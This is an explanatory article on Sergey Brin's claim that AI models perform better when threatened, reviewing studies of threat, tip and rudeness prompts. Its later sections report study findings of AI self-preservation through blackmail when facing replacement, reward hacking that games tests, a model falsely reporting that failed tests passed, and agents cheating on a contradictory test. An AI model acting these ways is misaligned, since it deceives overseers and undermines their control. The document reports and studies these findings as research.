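# Sergey Brin's May 2025 claim that AI models perform better when threatened

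## What Brin said, and where the idea came from

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on stage in Miami that AI models give better results when people threaten them. The exchange took about half a minute, and Brin offered no figures. Programmers had already been sharing this trick for two years, but his remark gave it a famous endorsement. Researchers have since tested it.

The models in question are large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply by predicting it piece by piece. The text a user gives a model is the prompt. Each predicted piece depends on everything in the prompt, so any added sentence can change the answer, even one unrelated to the question. An incentive prompt adds a promised reward, a penalty or an emotional appeal to the task. A threat prompt is an incentive prompt in which the user warns that something bad will happen,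 to the model or to someone else, if the model gets the answer wrong or doesn't complete the task.

### The exchange in Miami

Brin was a surprise guest at a live show of All-In, a podcast by the investors and entrepreneurs Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. All-In's schedule lists the show for Saturday 3 May at the Fontainebleau in Miami Beach. Six days later, in All-In's *Fed Hesitates on Tariffs, The New Mag 7, Death of VC*, Friedberg called Brin "very casual, very chill" and suggested publishing the conversation on its own. It was released on 20 May as *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder* (All-In, 2025), which runs 33 minutes. The Singju Post (2025), which published a transcript, mistakenly gives the release date as the interview date.

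The remark comes about eight and a quarter minutes into All-In's *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder*, according to an automatic transcript. Calacanis was telling a story about Gemini, Google's family of models. He had asked it how many people die in Formula One per mile driven. Gemini's first answer was that this would be hard to work out, so he gave it permission to take its best shot. He said that he gets "sassy" with the model and that this works for him.

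Brin said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them," including Google's. He called this "a weird thing" that people in AI don't circulate much. When this met with surprise, he added, "Like with physical violence," and said that people feel weird about that, so "we don't really talk about that." Calacanis joked that he had threatened Gemini with not being fabulous. Brin replied that, "historically," you just tell the model you are going to kidnap it if it doesn't do as you ask. In both transcripts he then begins a sentence with "They actually" but doesn't finish it, because someone starts another question and Calacanis returns to his story about Gemini.

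Both transcripts are rough, and The Singju Post attributes some of the hosts' lines to Brin. The quotations in Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* and Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* resolve most of the doubt about his wording. They agree on every important phrase, and both end the kidnapping line with "blah blah blah", which neither transcript includes.

The story that prompted Brin's remark is poor evidence for it. Calacanis did not seriously threaten Gemini, and he also changed the task by telling it that an estimate would do. That change explains the fuller answer at least as well as the sass does.

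Brin's own claim was broad. He said that all models tend to do better when physically threatened, and "tend to" was his only qualification. He did not say which tasks he meant, how large the effect was or how he knew. "Better" could mean more correct answers, longer answers, closer obedience to instructions or fewer refusals, and a threat could help with one of these without helping with the rest.

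It is unclear what Brin meant by "historically". He may have meant that people used to threaten older models, in which case the claim might not cover the models of 2025, or only that kidnapping is the stock example. The present tense of "tend to do better" favours the second reading, but it is weak evidence because Brin was chatting casually on a couch, with a glass of white wine in front of him, as Laptop Mag noted. Although the tone was light, he presented the effect as something that people in the field know and prefer not to mention, which suggests he was at least partly serious.

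Brin's job gives the remark some weight. He had returned to work at Google, and earlier in the interview he described being close to pre-training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and more recently to post-training, which shapes how the finished model responds. Someone in that position hears what engineers there believe about prompts and could have seen internal results. But the only experiments he mentioned were "little baby experiments" during pre-training, which he ran mostly for fun and didn't connect with threats. He would also learn little about rival companies' models from working on Gemini, and his claim covered those too.

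### How the remark changed in the retelling

The podcast itself was the first to shorten Brin's remarks. The line about threats comes seventeen seconds into the episode, in an opening montage of highlights, followed by "Like with physical violence" and then a clip on another subject. The montage omits the sassy Gemini story and the word "historically".

MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* merged Brin's separate lines into one sentence about models that do better "when you threaten them with physical violence", which omits the word "all" and the pause in which he added the violence. In a passage that Search Engine Journal reprinted, the Wharton School researchers who later tested the claim quote it as "models tend to do better if you threaten them", which is accurate but also omits "all".

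On 31 May the Chinese outlet IT Home reported the remark, and PassionateGeekz translated IT Home's version back into English. In the retranslation, Brin says that he is unsure how many people in the AI community know about the effect, but that "based on our tests" almost all models perform better after a threat. Those four words appear in neither transcript, nor in the reports that quote him directly. They matter more than the other slips because they turn an unsupported aside into a report of Google's own research. Anyone who has read that Google tested this has probably read a version derived from the retranslation. dev.ua's *Google co-founder claims AI works better when threatened*, another retelling that passed through translation, reverses the claim in one line: "He says the threat of AI makes him work better."

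Most of the early coverage expressed surprise. Windows Report's *Google Co-founder Says AI Responds Better When You Threaten It* called Brin's claim "probably the strangest claim made so far." Laptop Mag worried that people who bully a chatbot all day might start talking to other people that way. It also mentioned that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said a few weeks earlier that processing users' "please" and "thank you" costs the company tens of millions of dollars. PassionateGeekz also contrasted polite users with Brin's advice. Threats wouldn't reduce the processing cost, since a threat adds at least as many words to a prompt as "please" does. Neither Windows Central nor Laptop Mag printed a reply from Google or any further explanation from Brin.

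A more practical worry is that advice on getting better answers can also help people get around a model's refusals, because people use pressure and trickery in prompts for that too.

### Tips, stakes and death threats, 2023–2024

Brin was not quite right to suggest that the field keeps quiet about threatening models. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2024), has described adding "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions in March 2023, when OpenAI first let programmers build on ChatGPT. The bot had been ignoring parts of a long list of rules, and after the threat it followed them. Stories like this kept the belief going, but they are hard to learn from because people rarely rerun the same request many times without the threat.

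The first large experiment, in July 2023, used encouragement. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, usually called EmotionPrompt after its method, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven sentences to add to the end of a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career." None was a threat, and the sharpest was "You'd better be sure." They tested the sentences on six models, using 45 tasks from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The paper reports relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

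One can get those percentages from the paper's table of averages only by using the best-scoring of the eleven sentences, and a user cannot know in advance which sentence that will be. Choosing the best of eleven would also produce a gain if the sentences only changed the answers at random. Across all eleven sentences, average accuracy on Instruction Induction was 51.98%, compared with 51.65% for the same prompt with nothing added, a gain of a third of a percentage point. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. Prompts that included five worked examples showed a larger average gain, about two points.

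On BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average score rose from 10.16 to 10.61. The 115% figure matches the mean of two best-case gains, 17% on human-written prompts and 213% on program-written ones. The 213% gain started from a score of 2.39, so a rise of five points more than tripled the score.

Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions. Answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average, though scores varied widely between raters. The appeals may therefore have improved how the answers read more than how often they were right. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) later found that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varies by task, model and emotion.

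A joke about money made the idea popular. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, the programmer Theia Vogel had been joking online about ChatGPT wanting a tip for checking code, and another user wondered whether a tip would improve its work. Vogel tried it on a programming request and posted the result on 1 December 2023. Search Engine Journal reported that replies were 2% shorter than the baseline when the prompt ruled out a tip, 6% longer when it offered $20 and 11% longer when it offered $200. Each figure was an average over five replies and measured only length, but Windows Central included accuracy in the headline of *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*.

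Over the following month, Salinas and Morstatter tested Vogel's idea on eleven tasks and measured accuracy, reporting the results in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). Most of the tasks ask the model to choose a label, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic or a comment is toxic. The researchers ran ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's open model Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

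| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip" | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

The smallest model gained more than ten points when offered a $1 or $10 tip. The largest Llama lost accuracy with every offer, and larger offers lowered it further, while ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. Testing only the smallest model would have made tipping look very effective.

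Salinas and Morstatter also found that adding a single space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, yet shifted overall accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, because about as many answers got worse as got better. This helps explain why such beliefs last. Someone who adds a threat after a bad answer will sometimes get a good one and naturally credit the threat.

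Woolf returned to the subject in February 2024 and, unlike the others, included real threat prompts. Woolf first asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for stories of exactly 200 characters, generating a hundred for each incentive. The rewards included $500, world peace and entry into heaven, and the penalties included fines, illness, dismissal and death. A $1,000 fine brought the average length closest to the target, and "You will die" worked much better in capitals than in lower case. But in most cases the lengths with an incentive were not statistically distinguishable from those without one, and Woolf drew no conclusions from the few exceptions.

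For the second test, Woolf had GPT-4 write a short news article under each of a hundred combinations of reward and penalty, then grade the articles as a newspaper editor would. No incentive stood out, and one of the best-rated articles came from a prompt with neither a reward nor a threat. Woolf called the results "currently inconclusive" and wanted larger samples. Neither test asked the model a question with a right answer, so neither measured accuracy, which is what most people would take "do better" to mean.

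## Do threats make answers more accurate?

To measure a threat's effect on accuracy, researchers ask a model the same benchmark questions with and without the threat, then compare the percentage it gets right with the threat to the percentage without it, called the baseline. Models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so a fair test has to repeat each question.

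Researchers at the Wharton School and Pennsylvania State University have tested how explicit threats affect accuracy. In the Wharton tests, threats made no meaningful difference overall. In the Penn State tests, every gain from a threat was smaller than 1.5 percentage points, and each model that gained in one study lost accuracy in another.

### The Wharton test of Brin's claim

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with free use of the web get 34%. The second set was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gets about 10% right.

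The researchers wrote eight passages to add to the questions. Three were one-line threats: to punch the model, to report it to HR and to kick a puppy. A fourth imitated an email between two colleagues, warning that the model would "need to be shut down and replaced" unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Two offered tips, one of $1,000 and the other of $1 trillion, and another was the EmotionPrompt study's line about the user's career. The last told the model that it was an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had died for not checking their work, and that good work would earn $1 billion.

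The researchers asked five models every question 25 times with each passage and 25 times with none: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. For each prompt, each model gave 4,950 answers on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

Meincke and colleagues found 5 statistically significant differences from the baseline on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. Fourteen of the 15 were on the two Gemini models, one was on o4-mini, and none were on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

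The fifteen significant differences came from 80 comparisons, covering eight passages, five models and two benchmarks. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so about four of the 80 would pass even if none of the passages had any effect. Fifteen is well above four, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the count overstates the evidence, because all eight comparisons for a model on a benchmark use the same baseline. If that baseline happens to come out low, several passages look helpful at once.

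The clearest effect of a threat came from the shutdown email, which sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story produced the largest gain, close to ten points, on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That passage combines a dead predecessor with a huge reward, an appeal to pity and an instruction to do the task fully, so the gain can't be credited to the threat. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of that model. None of the effects they single out came from the threat to punch, which is the closest of the eight prompts to Brin's "physical violence".

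Accuracy on single questions varied much more than the averages. Some passages raised accuracy on a question by up to 36 percentage points and others lowered it by up to 35, with no reliable way to predict the effect in advance. Part of this variation is probably chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 identical prompts will differ by 28 points or more about once in 15 tries, and by 36 or more about once in 65. With hundreds of questions, eight passages and five models, some differences of that size will turn up even if the passages have no effect.

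### From rude prompts to death threats at Penn State

The best-known evidence for harsh prompts appeared in October 2025, two months after the Wharton report. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Penn State reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of questions right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. News outlets were still covering the result a year later, as in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. But the test had only 50 questions, so the four-point gap amounts to two questions. The very rude prompts also contained insults, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out", but no threats.

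The gap almost vanished when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the experiment in February 2026. *Mind Your Tone* reports averages over ten runs of 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones, a difference of a fifth of a question. Neutral prompts, which had nothing added, did worst at 80.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed a similar pattern with wider gaps, scoring 92% on very rude prompts, 90% on very polite ones and 84% on neutral ones. Its scores were identical in all ten runs, so the repeats added no information, and the eight-point gap between very rude and neutral prompts is a difference of only four questions.

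Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, scored at least 97% in every tone. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that more advanced models are "impervious to tones". A simpler explanation is that the questions were too easy for these models to show an effect. On a harder set in the same paper, GPT-5-nano did lose 11 points under threats.

That harder set had 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. For this part of the work, published in May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar added a flattering tone and a threatening one. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Another told the model to answer or face death. Kumar and Dobariya returned to the same kind of test in July 2026 in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again with 570 MMLU questions, the same four models and ten runs.

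The table gives accuracy with the threat minus accuracy with the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.05 | +0.88 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect of threats reversed between May and July for three of the four models. GPT-5-nano answered about 63 fewer of the 570 questions correctly when threatened in May, but three more in July. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered seven or eight more correctly under threat in May and nine fewer in July. Only Flash Lite did worse under threat both times, and its deficit shrank from 38 questions to seven.

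Chance does not explain the May results, although 80 comparisons can produce some differences by chance. Dobariya and Kumar compared six tones with neutral on each model and used Holm's method to correct for the number of comparisons. The method uses each comparison's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on, which makes it harder for any result to count as significant. All four differences in the May column remained significant. They are therefore dependable for those threats in that set-up, but they can't show that other threats would have the same effect, or that the same threats would if the model had to answer differently.

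In July, nearly everything changed except the models and the type of question. The new threat included an order to answer "instantly" and a warning that a wrong answer would get the model's environment "wiped and permanently terminated". The neutral prompt, which in May was the bare question, became a 20-word instruction to provide the letter of the correct option. The earlier instructions asked for a letter and no explanation, while the July ones asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya also switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning and set randomness to zero on every model except GPT-5-nano. With so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which reversed the signs.

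The measured effect of a threat depends on the baseline. On Gemini 2.5 Flash in May, all six tones scored higher than the bare question, including polite prompts, which gained half a point. So a good part of the threat's 1.3-point gain may have come from adding any sentence at all. The July baseline has a different problem, because it called for a single letter while the general instructions called for the reasoning too.

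Based on both studies, requiring a model to show its steps may improve accuracy more than threatening it. On neutral prompts, Flash Lite scored 70.9% when it had to give only a letter and 88.25% when it had to show its steps, and GPT-4o rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. Other changes may explain some of these gains, but no threat in either study raised accuracy by close to 17 points.

Research on rudeness without threats is also mixed. Dobariya and Kumar describe a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, *Should We Respect LLMs?*, in which very rude prompts led to more wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the rudest prompts (76.47%) than on the most polite (75.82%). In a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, rudeness lowered the accuracy of a GPT and a Llama model on some humanities tasks but hardly affected Gemini.

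Models did worse under threat in five of the table's eight comparisons and better in three. These results give little support to a claim about all models, but the evidence has gaps. None of the tests used a kidnapping threat, which was Brin's example, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. Dobariya and Kumar chose popular, inexpensive models, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, most users can no longer get GPT-4o. Newer models may respond differently to threats, for better or worse.

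### Do threats make answers shorter?

The July study also counted output tokens, the units of generated text that users pay for. In November 2026 Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "Rude, threatening language expressing urgency elicits shorter responses" and that polite or flattering prompts produce longer ones. Whether threats shorten responses depends on what they are compared with.

Threats made the average answer longer than neutral prompts did on three of the four models: by 1.5% on GPT-5-nano, 18% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31% on Flash Lite. They made GPT-4o's answers about 3% shorter. Kumar's statement fits the results better when threats are compared with polite and flattering prompts, because threats produced shorter answers than those prompts did on every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they produced the longest answers of all seven tones.

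In Kumar and Dobariya's study, rude prompts without a threat shortened answers on three models. But the rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", so the models may have been following that instruction. The study's most quoted figure, a 44.3% difference in output tokens, compares Flash Lite's answers to polite prompts (2,195 tokens on average) with its answers to neutral ones (1,222), so it doesn't measure the effect of threats or rudeness.

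### The paper that reports gains of 1,336%

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) seems to support Brin strongly. It reports "performance enhancements" of up to 1,336% under threats, based on 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, from translation to policy evaluation.

Most of the threats would not count as threats in Brin's sense. The five kinds were a warning of serious consequences, a warning that people would be harmed if the analysis was inadequate, a demand from senior leadership, an urgent deadline, and a role as an expert whose reputation depended on the work. None threatened the model with violence or shutdown. The 1,336% gain was in the amount of formal language Claude used when it evaluated a policy in the expert role.

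Samancioglu used eleven measures, which cover length, sentence structure, vocabulary, formality, defensive wording, words that express certainty or analysis, and how closely an answer resembles reference texts from its field. None of them measures accuracy, so a long, formal report full of invented figures could score very well.

The paper's programming example shows the problem. When asked for a Python function to sort a list of integers, the model first gave a two-line answer that called Python's built-in sorting function. When the prompt added a senior engineer's role and warned of serious consequences if the code failed, the answer grew from 89 characters to 1,247. It now had input checks, error messages and tests, but it still sorted the list with the same built-in function. Samancioglu counts this as a 1,302% increase in length and a significant enhancement. The extra checks might be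 useful in a critical system, but the short answer already did what the user asked.

Even on these measures, the results don't favour threats overall. Samancioglu found significant positive effects in 176 responses, about 5% of the total, and significant negative effects in roughly a third of the conditions. In the combination that produced the 1,336% gain, the certainty score fell by 77.8%. The paper does suggest that high stakes and a professional role can make answers longer, more formal and more structured. Someone who likes such answers could reasonably feel that the model was doing better, which may be part of the trick's appeal.

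### Swearing in real conversations

In November 2026, some of the press coverage became critical of harsh prompts. The headline of Caddy (2026), *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, included the claim that being rude to AI "could be making its answers worse". The coverage was based on an analysis by the company Searchable of about 8 million messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026.

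The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* that the chatbot had fixed the problem by the end of the conversation after 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones. The problem remained unfixed after 35% of complaints with swearing and 24% of calm ones. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, instead gives the share of problems solved as 24% with insults and 35% without, which looks like a garbled version of the unfixed figures.

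A ten-point gap over so many messages is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that swearing made the answers worse. Nobody randomly assigned users to swear or stay calm. According to 葉, 52% of abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* likewise reports that abuse was most common when chatbots didn't do what users had asked. People probably swear more when a problem is hard and the third or fourth attempt has failed, and a chatbot is least likely to fix those problems however politely they ask.

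Evidence from other conversations fits this explanation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules tended to come in the user's first message, while insults and threats built up as the conversation went on, which the paper links to frustration. If users become abusive late in conversations that are already going badly, abuse will correlate with poor results even if it doesn't cause them.

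Calm complaints may also contain better information. Writing that the total in the third row is wrong gives the model an error to correct, which swearing alone does not. To separate the effect of swearing from that of vagueness, researchers would have to send the same correction with and without swearing, at the same point in the same conversation.

Benchmark tests like those at Wharton and Penn State control the wording, but they put each question in a fresh prompt, so they can't show what repeated abuse does. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) introduces a five-turn test in which a hostile user asks for ordinary help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The test measures whether the assistant keeps helping, pauses or ends the conversation, not whether its answers are correct. If assistants withdraw, abuse could leave more problems unsolved without making individual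 answers less accurate.

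## What a threat changes in a model's output

A model has no body, so threats of violence or kidnapping are empty, but they are still part of the prompt and can change the answer. Dobariya and Kumar point out that, unlike a model, a human expert can consciously ignore "answer correctly OR ELSE". Whether a threat should help or hurt the answer depends on which of several explanations is right.

### Extra words, instructions and distraction

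A threat may simply work like any other added text. Salinas and Morstatter changed hundreds of ChatGPT's answers by adding a single space, so a sentence about destroying the model should change some too, as should an equally long sentence about the weather. The Penn State results of May 2026 fit this idea on one model but not on another. The flattering passages that Dobariya and Kumar print as examples are 24 and 31 words long, and their threats are 11 to 21. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the longer flattery lowered the score by ten points and the threats lowered it by seven. On GPT-5-nano, the threats lowered the score by 11 points and the flattery by only four, so length can't be the whole explanation there.

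Threats also tend to carry instructions. Someone who writes "check every step or I'll shut you down" has asked for checking, and could have asked for it politely. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that mixed threat and instruction on five models, generating about 180,000 pieces of code in total across the study. The "Pressure" prompt said that the model must do the task, that the user would be watching, that failure would have "very negative consequences" and that the work had to meet the highest possible standard. It was associated with less correct and less secure code. The demand for high standards evidently didn't make up for the rest of the prompt, but the comparison can't show which of the four parts did the harm.

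*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) came closer to keeping the instructions the same across conditions. WUJI, an independent researcher, gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging scenarios with no extra prompt, a fear-based prompt ("Deliver excellence or be replaced") or a trust-based prompt. Both added prompts demanded thoroughness. Over five runs, the model found an average of 38.6 hidden bugs with no extra prompt, 42.4 with the fear prompt and 48.2 with the trust prompt. The gain from fear could easily be chance, though five runs are too few to rule out a small benefit. The gain from trust is hard to attribute to kindness because the trust prompt, which WUJI designed, also contained a five-step debugging method.

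Instructions don't fully explain the effects of threats either. The Penn State threat to destroy the model added no new instructions to the question, yet it was one of the prompts that hurt GPT-5-nano's performance.

Distraction explains why the shutdown email lowered the Gemini models' scores in the tests by Meincke and colleagues. Replying to an email is sensible, and a friendly one might have lowered scores just as much. But distraction can't explain higher scores, and a one-line threat such as "I will punch you!" gives a model much less to reply to.

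### Patterns from human text

Models learn from human writing, in which threats have consequences. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive wording may produce short, task-focused replies simply because the two occur together in the training text. This wouldn't require the model to understand persuasion. But high stakes go with extra care in some texts and with panic in others, so the explanation could fit either better or worse performance. It can be tested only if researchers predict beforehand which pattern a given threat should bring out.

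Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. Models answering as themselves took the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the prompt told them to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, they took it in 64 of 700. Under that instruction, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown, and in one answer it wrote that a day's delay "seems minor compared to my own survival." So some models can act like a frightened employee, but four of the seven never did, and an ordinary threat doesn't include an instruction to role-play.

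Dobariya and Kumar propose a more mechanical explanation, in which a controller detects the tone of a prompt and sends it to one of five reasoning modes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a threat would trigger deeper thinking and raise accuracy. On GPT-5-nano, the controller would classify the threat as an attempt to break the rules and direct the model's effort to safety checks. They call these modes "speculative at this point" and the mechanism a conjecture.

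Their only direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% across tones, which could also reflect longer answers or busy servers. Gemini 2.5 does use a kind of routing, but it selects which parameters process each token, not how hard the model thinks. The proposal is also hard to disprove, because any gain can be attributed to deeper thinking and any loss to safety checks. One later result is at least compatible with it. When Kumar and Dobariya switched off hidden reasoning in July, Gemini 2.5 Flash no longer benefited from threats, though switching it off was only one of many changes.

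### How Anthropic found "desperate" inside Claude

All of these explanations come from comparing prompts with replies. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the activations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model's network produces as it processes text. The researchers wanted to know whether particular patterns in those numbers correspond to particular emotions.

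The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers averaged the activations across each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to remove what the stories had in common. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of activations. Finally, to keep unrelated features out, they removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in emotionally neutral text.

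To check the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues tested them on a large collection of other documents, where each vector responded most strongly to passages that expressed its emotion. The "desperate" vector also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely to come next. In another check, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who reported taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

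These checks show that the vectors track emotional content. To test whether they affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector from the model's activations as it runs. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then ranked the activities using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

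Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour functional emotions, meaning behaviour modelled on a human emotion and driven by an internal representation of it. They say this does not imply any subjective experience, and what it might mean for a model's moral status is a separate question. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional claim is only partly justified, because the vectors alter output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

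### Desperation, calm and cheating

Of the tests that Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises, the ones closest to a threat come last. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." The released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

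The other test concerns reward hacking, which means passing the test for a task without doing the task as intended. Claude had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After several failures, it found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

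This matters for Brin's claim because pressure can raise a measured score while the work gets worse. The fast function passed the tests even though it was wrong in general, while the correct one failed because it was slow. Someone who looked only at the test results would conclude that the model does better under pressure. Reading the reply may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic found that adding "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Multiple-choice tests like those at Wharton and Penn State would not detect this kind of cheating because they offer much less room for it.

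In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also built a vector for a task going badly from stories about everyday jobs such as tuning pianos and laying tiles. On one impossible coding task, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting "desperation" cut this to 64%, and subtracting the going-badly vector cut it to 39%. A random vector of the same strength made no difference. On a second task, adding "desperation" raised Qwen's cheating rate from 41% to 83%.

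Doubling the suppression of the going-badly vector ended the cheating, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after receiving a message that it had failed, so a low cheating rate can also accompany poor work.

Steering results need some caution. The steering that worked in *Breaking Bad* was about ten times stronger than the natural rise before a cheat, so ordinary pressure probably has a much weaker effect. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, adding the going-badly vector didn't increase cheating. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model without steering never chose buttons that deleted a user's files or photographs, but a random vector made it choose them about as often as a "sadness" vector did. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found that "calm" and "desperate" vectors each raised a model's benchmark score by about two points,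 even though they point in partly opposite directions, which we wouldn't expect if desperation simply produced effort.

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test threats like Brin's, which is the largest gap in the evidence on his claim. In their early examples of fear, the danger is to the user, who has taken an overdose or is hiding from a burglar. The blackmail scenario does endanger the model, but the danger appears in office emails and nobody presents it as a reason to work harder. When users criticised the assistant or said that AI made them nervous, the activations just before the reply leaned towards calm. It would be a guess to say that "I'm going to kidnap you" activates "desperate" in Claude, let alone in every model.

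### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use coding tasks, some solvable and some with a faulty test that no honest solution can pass. Each task would come in five versions:

- the task alone
- the task with a threat: "Check every step, or I will shut you down"
- the task with a neutral sentence of the same length
- the task with the bare instruction: "Check every step"
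- the task with the instruction and a promised reward

Researchers would score correctness with hidden tests based on the specification, and record cheating separately.

If the effect comes from adding any text at all, the neutral sentence should change the results as much as the threat does. If it comes from the instruction, "Check every step" alone should match the threat. If high stakes matter, the threat and the reward should both outperform the bare instruction. Panic should appear only under the threat, probably as more cheating on the impossible tasks. Distraction would show up in replies that discuss the shutdown. To test the routing idea, researchers would also have to measure how much hidden reasoning each version produces. On an open-weight model, they could check whether the threat activates the model's representation of "desperate". They would need several wordings of each sentence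 and about 1,600 independent runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when the success rate is near 50%.

Ozer and Nti ran the nearest thing to a test of Brin's claim in September and October 2026. Five models worked as coding agents on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The prompt told them to follow the specification, but also said the team would accept the work when all tests passed. Some prompts added no pressure, some described repeated failure and criticism, and some threatened shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated to pass the contradictory test. The other three cheated in 68% of runs without pressure, 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, and 67% when it threatened shutdown.

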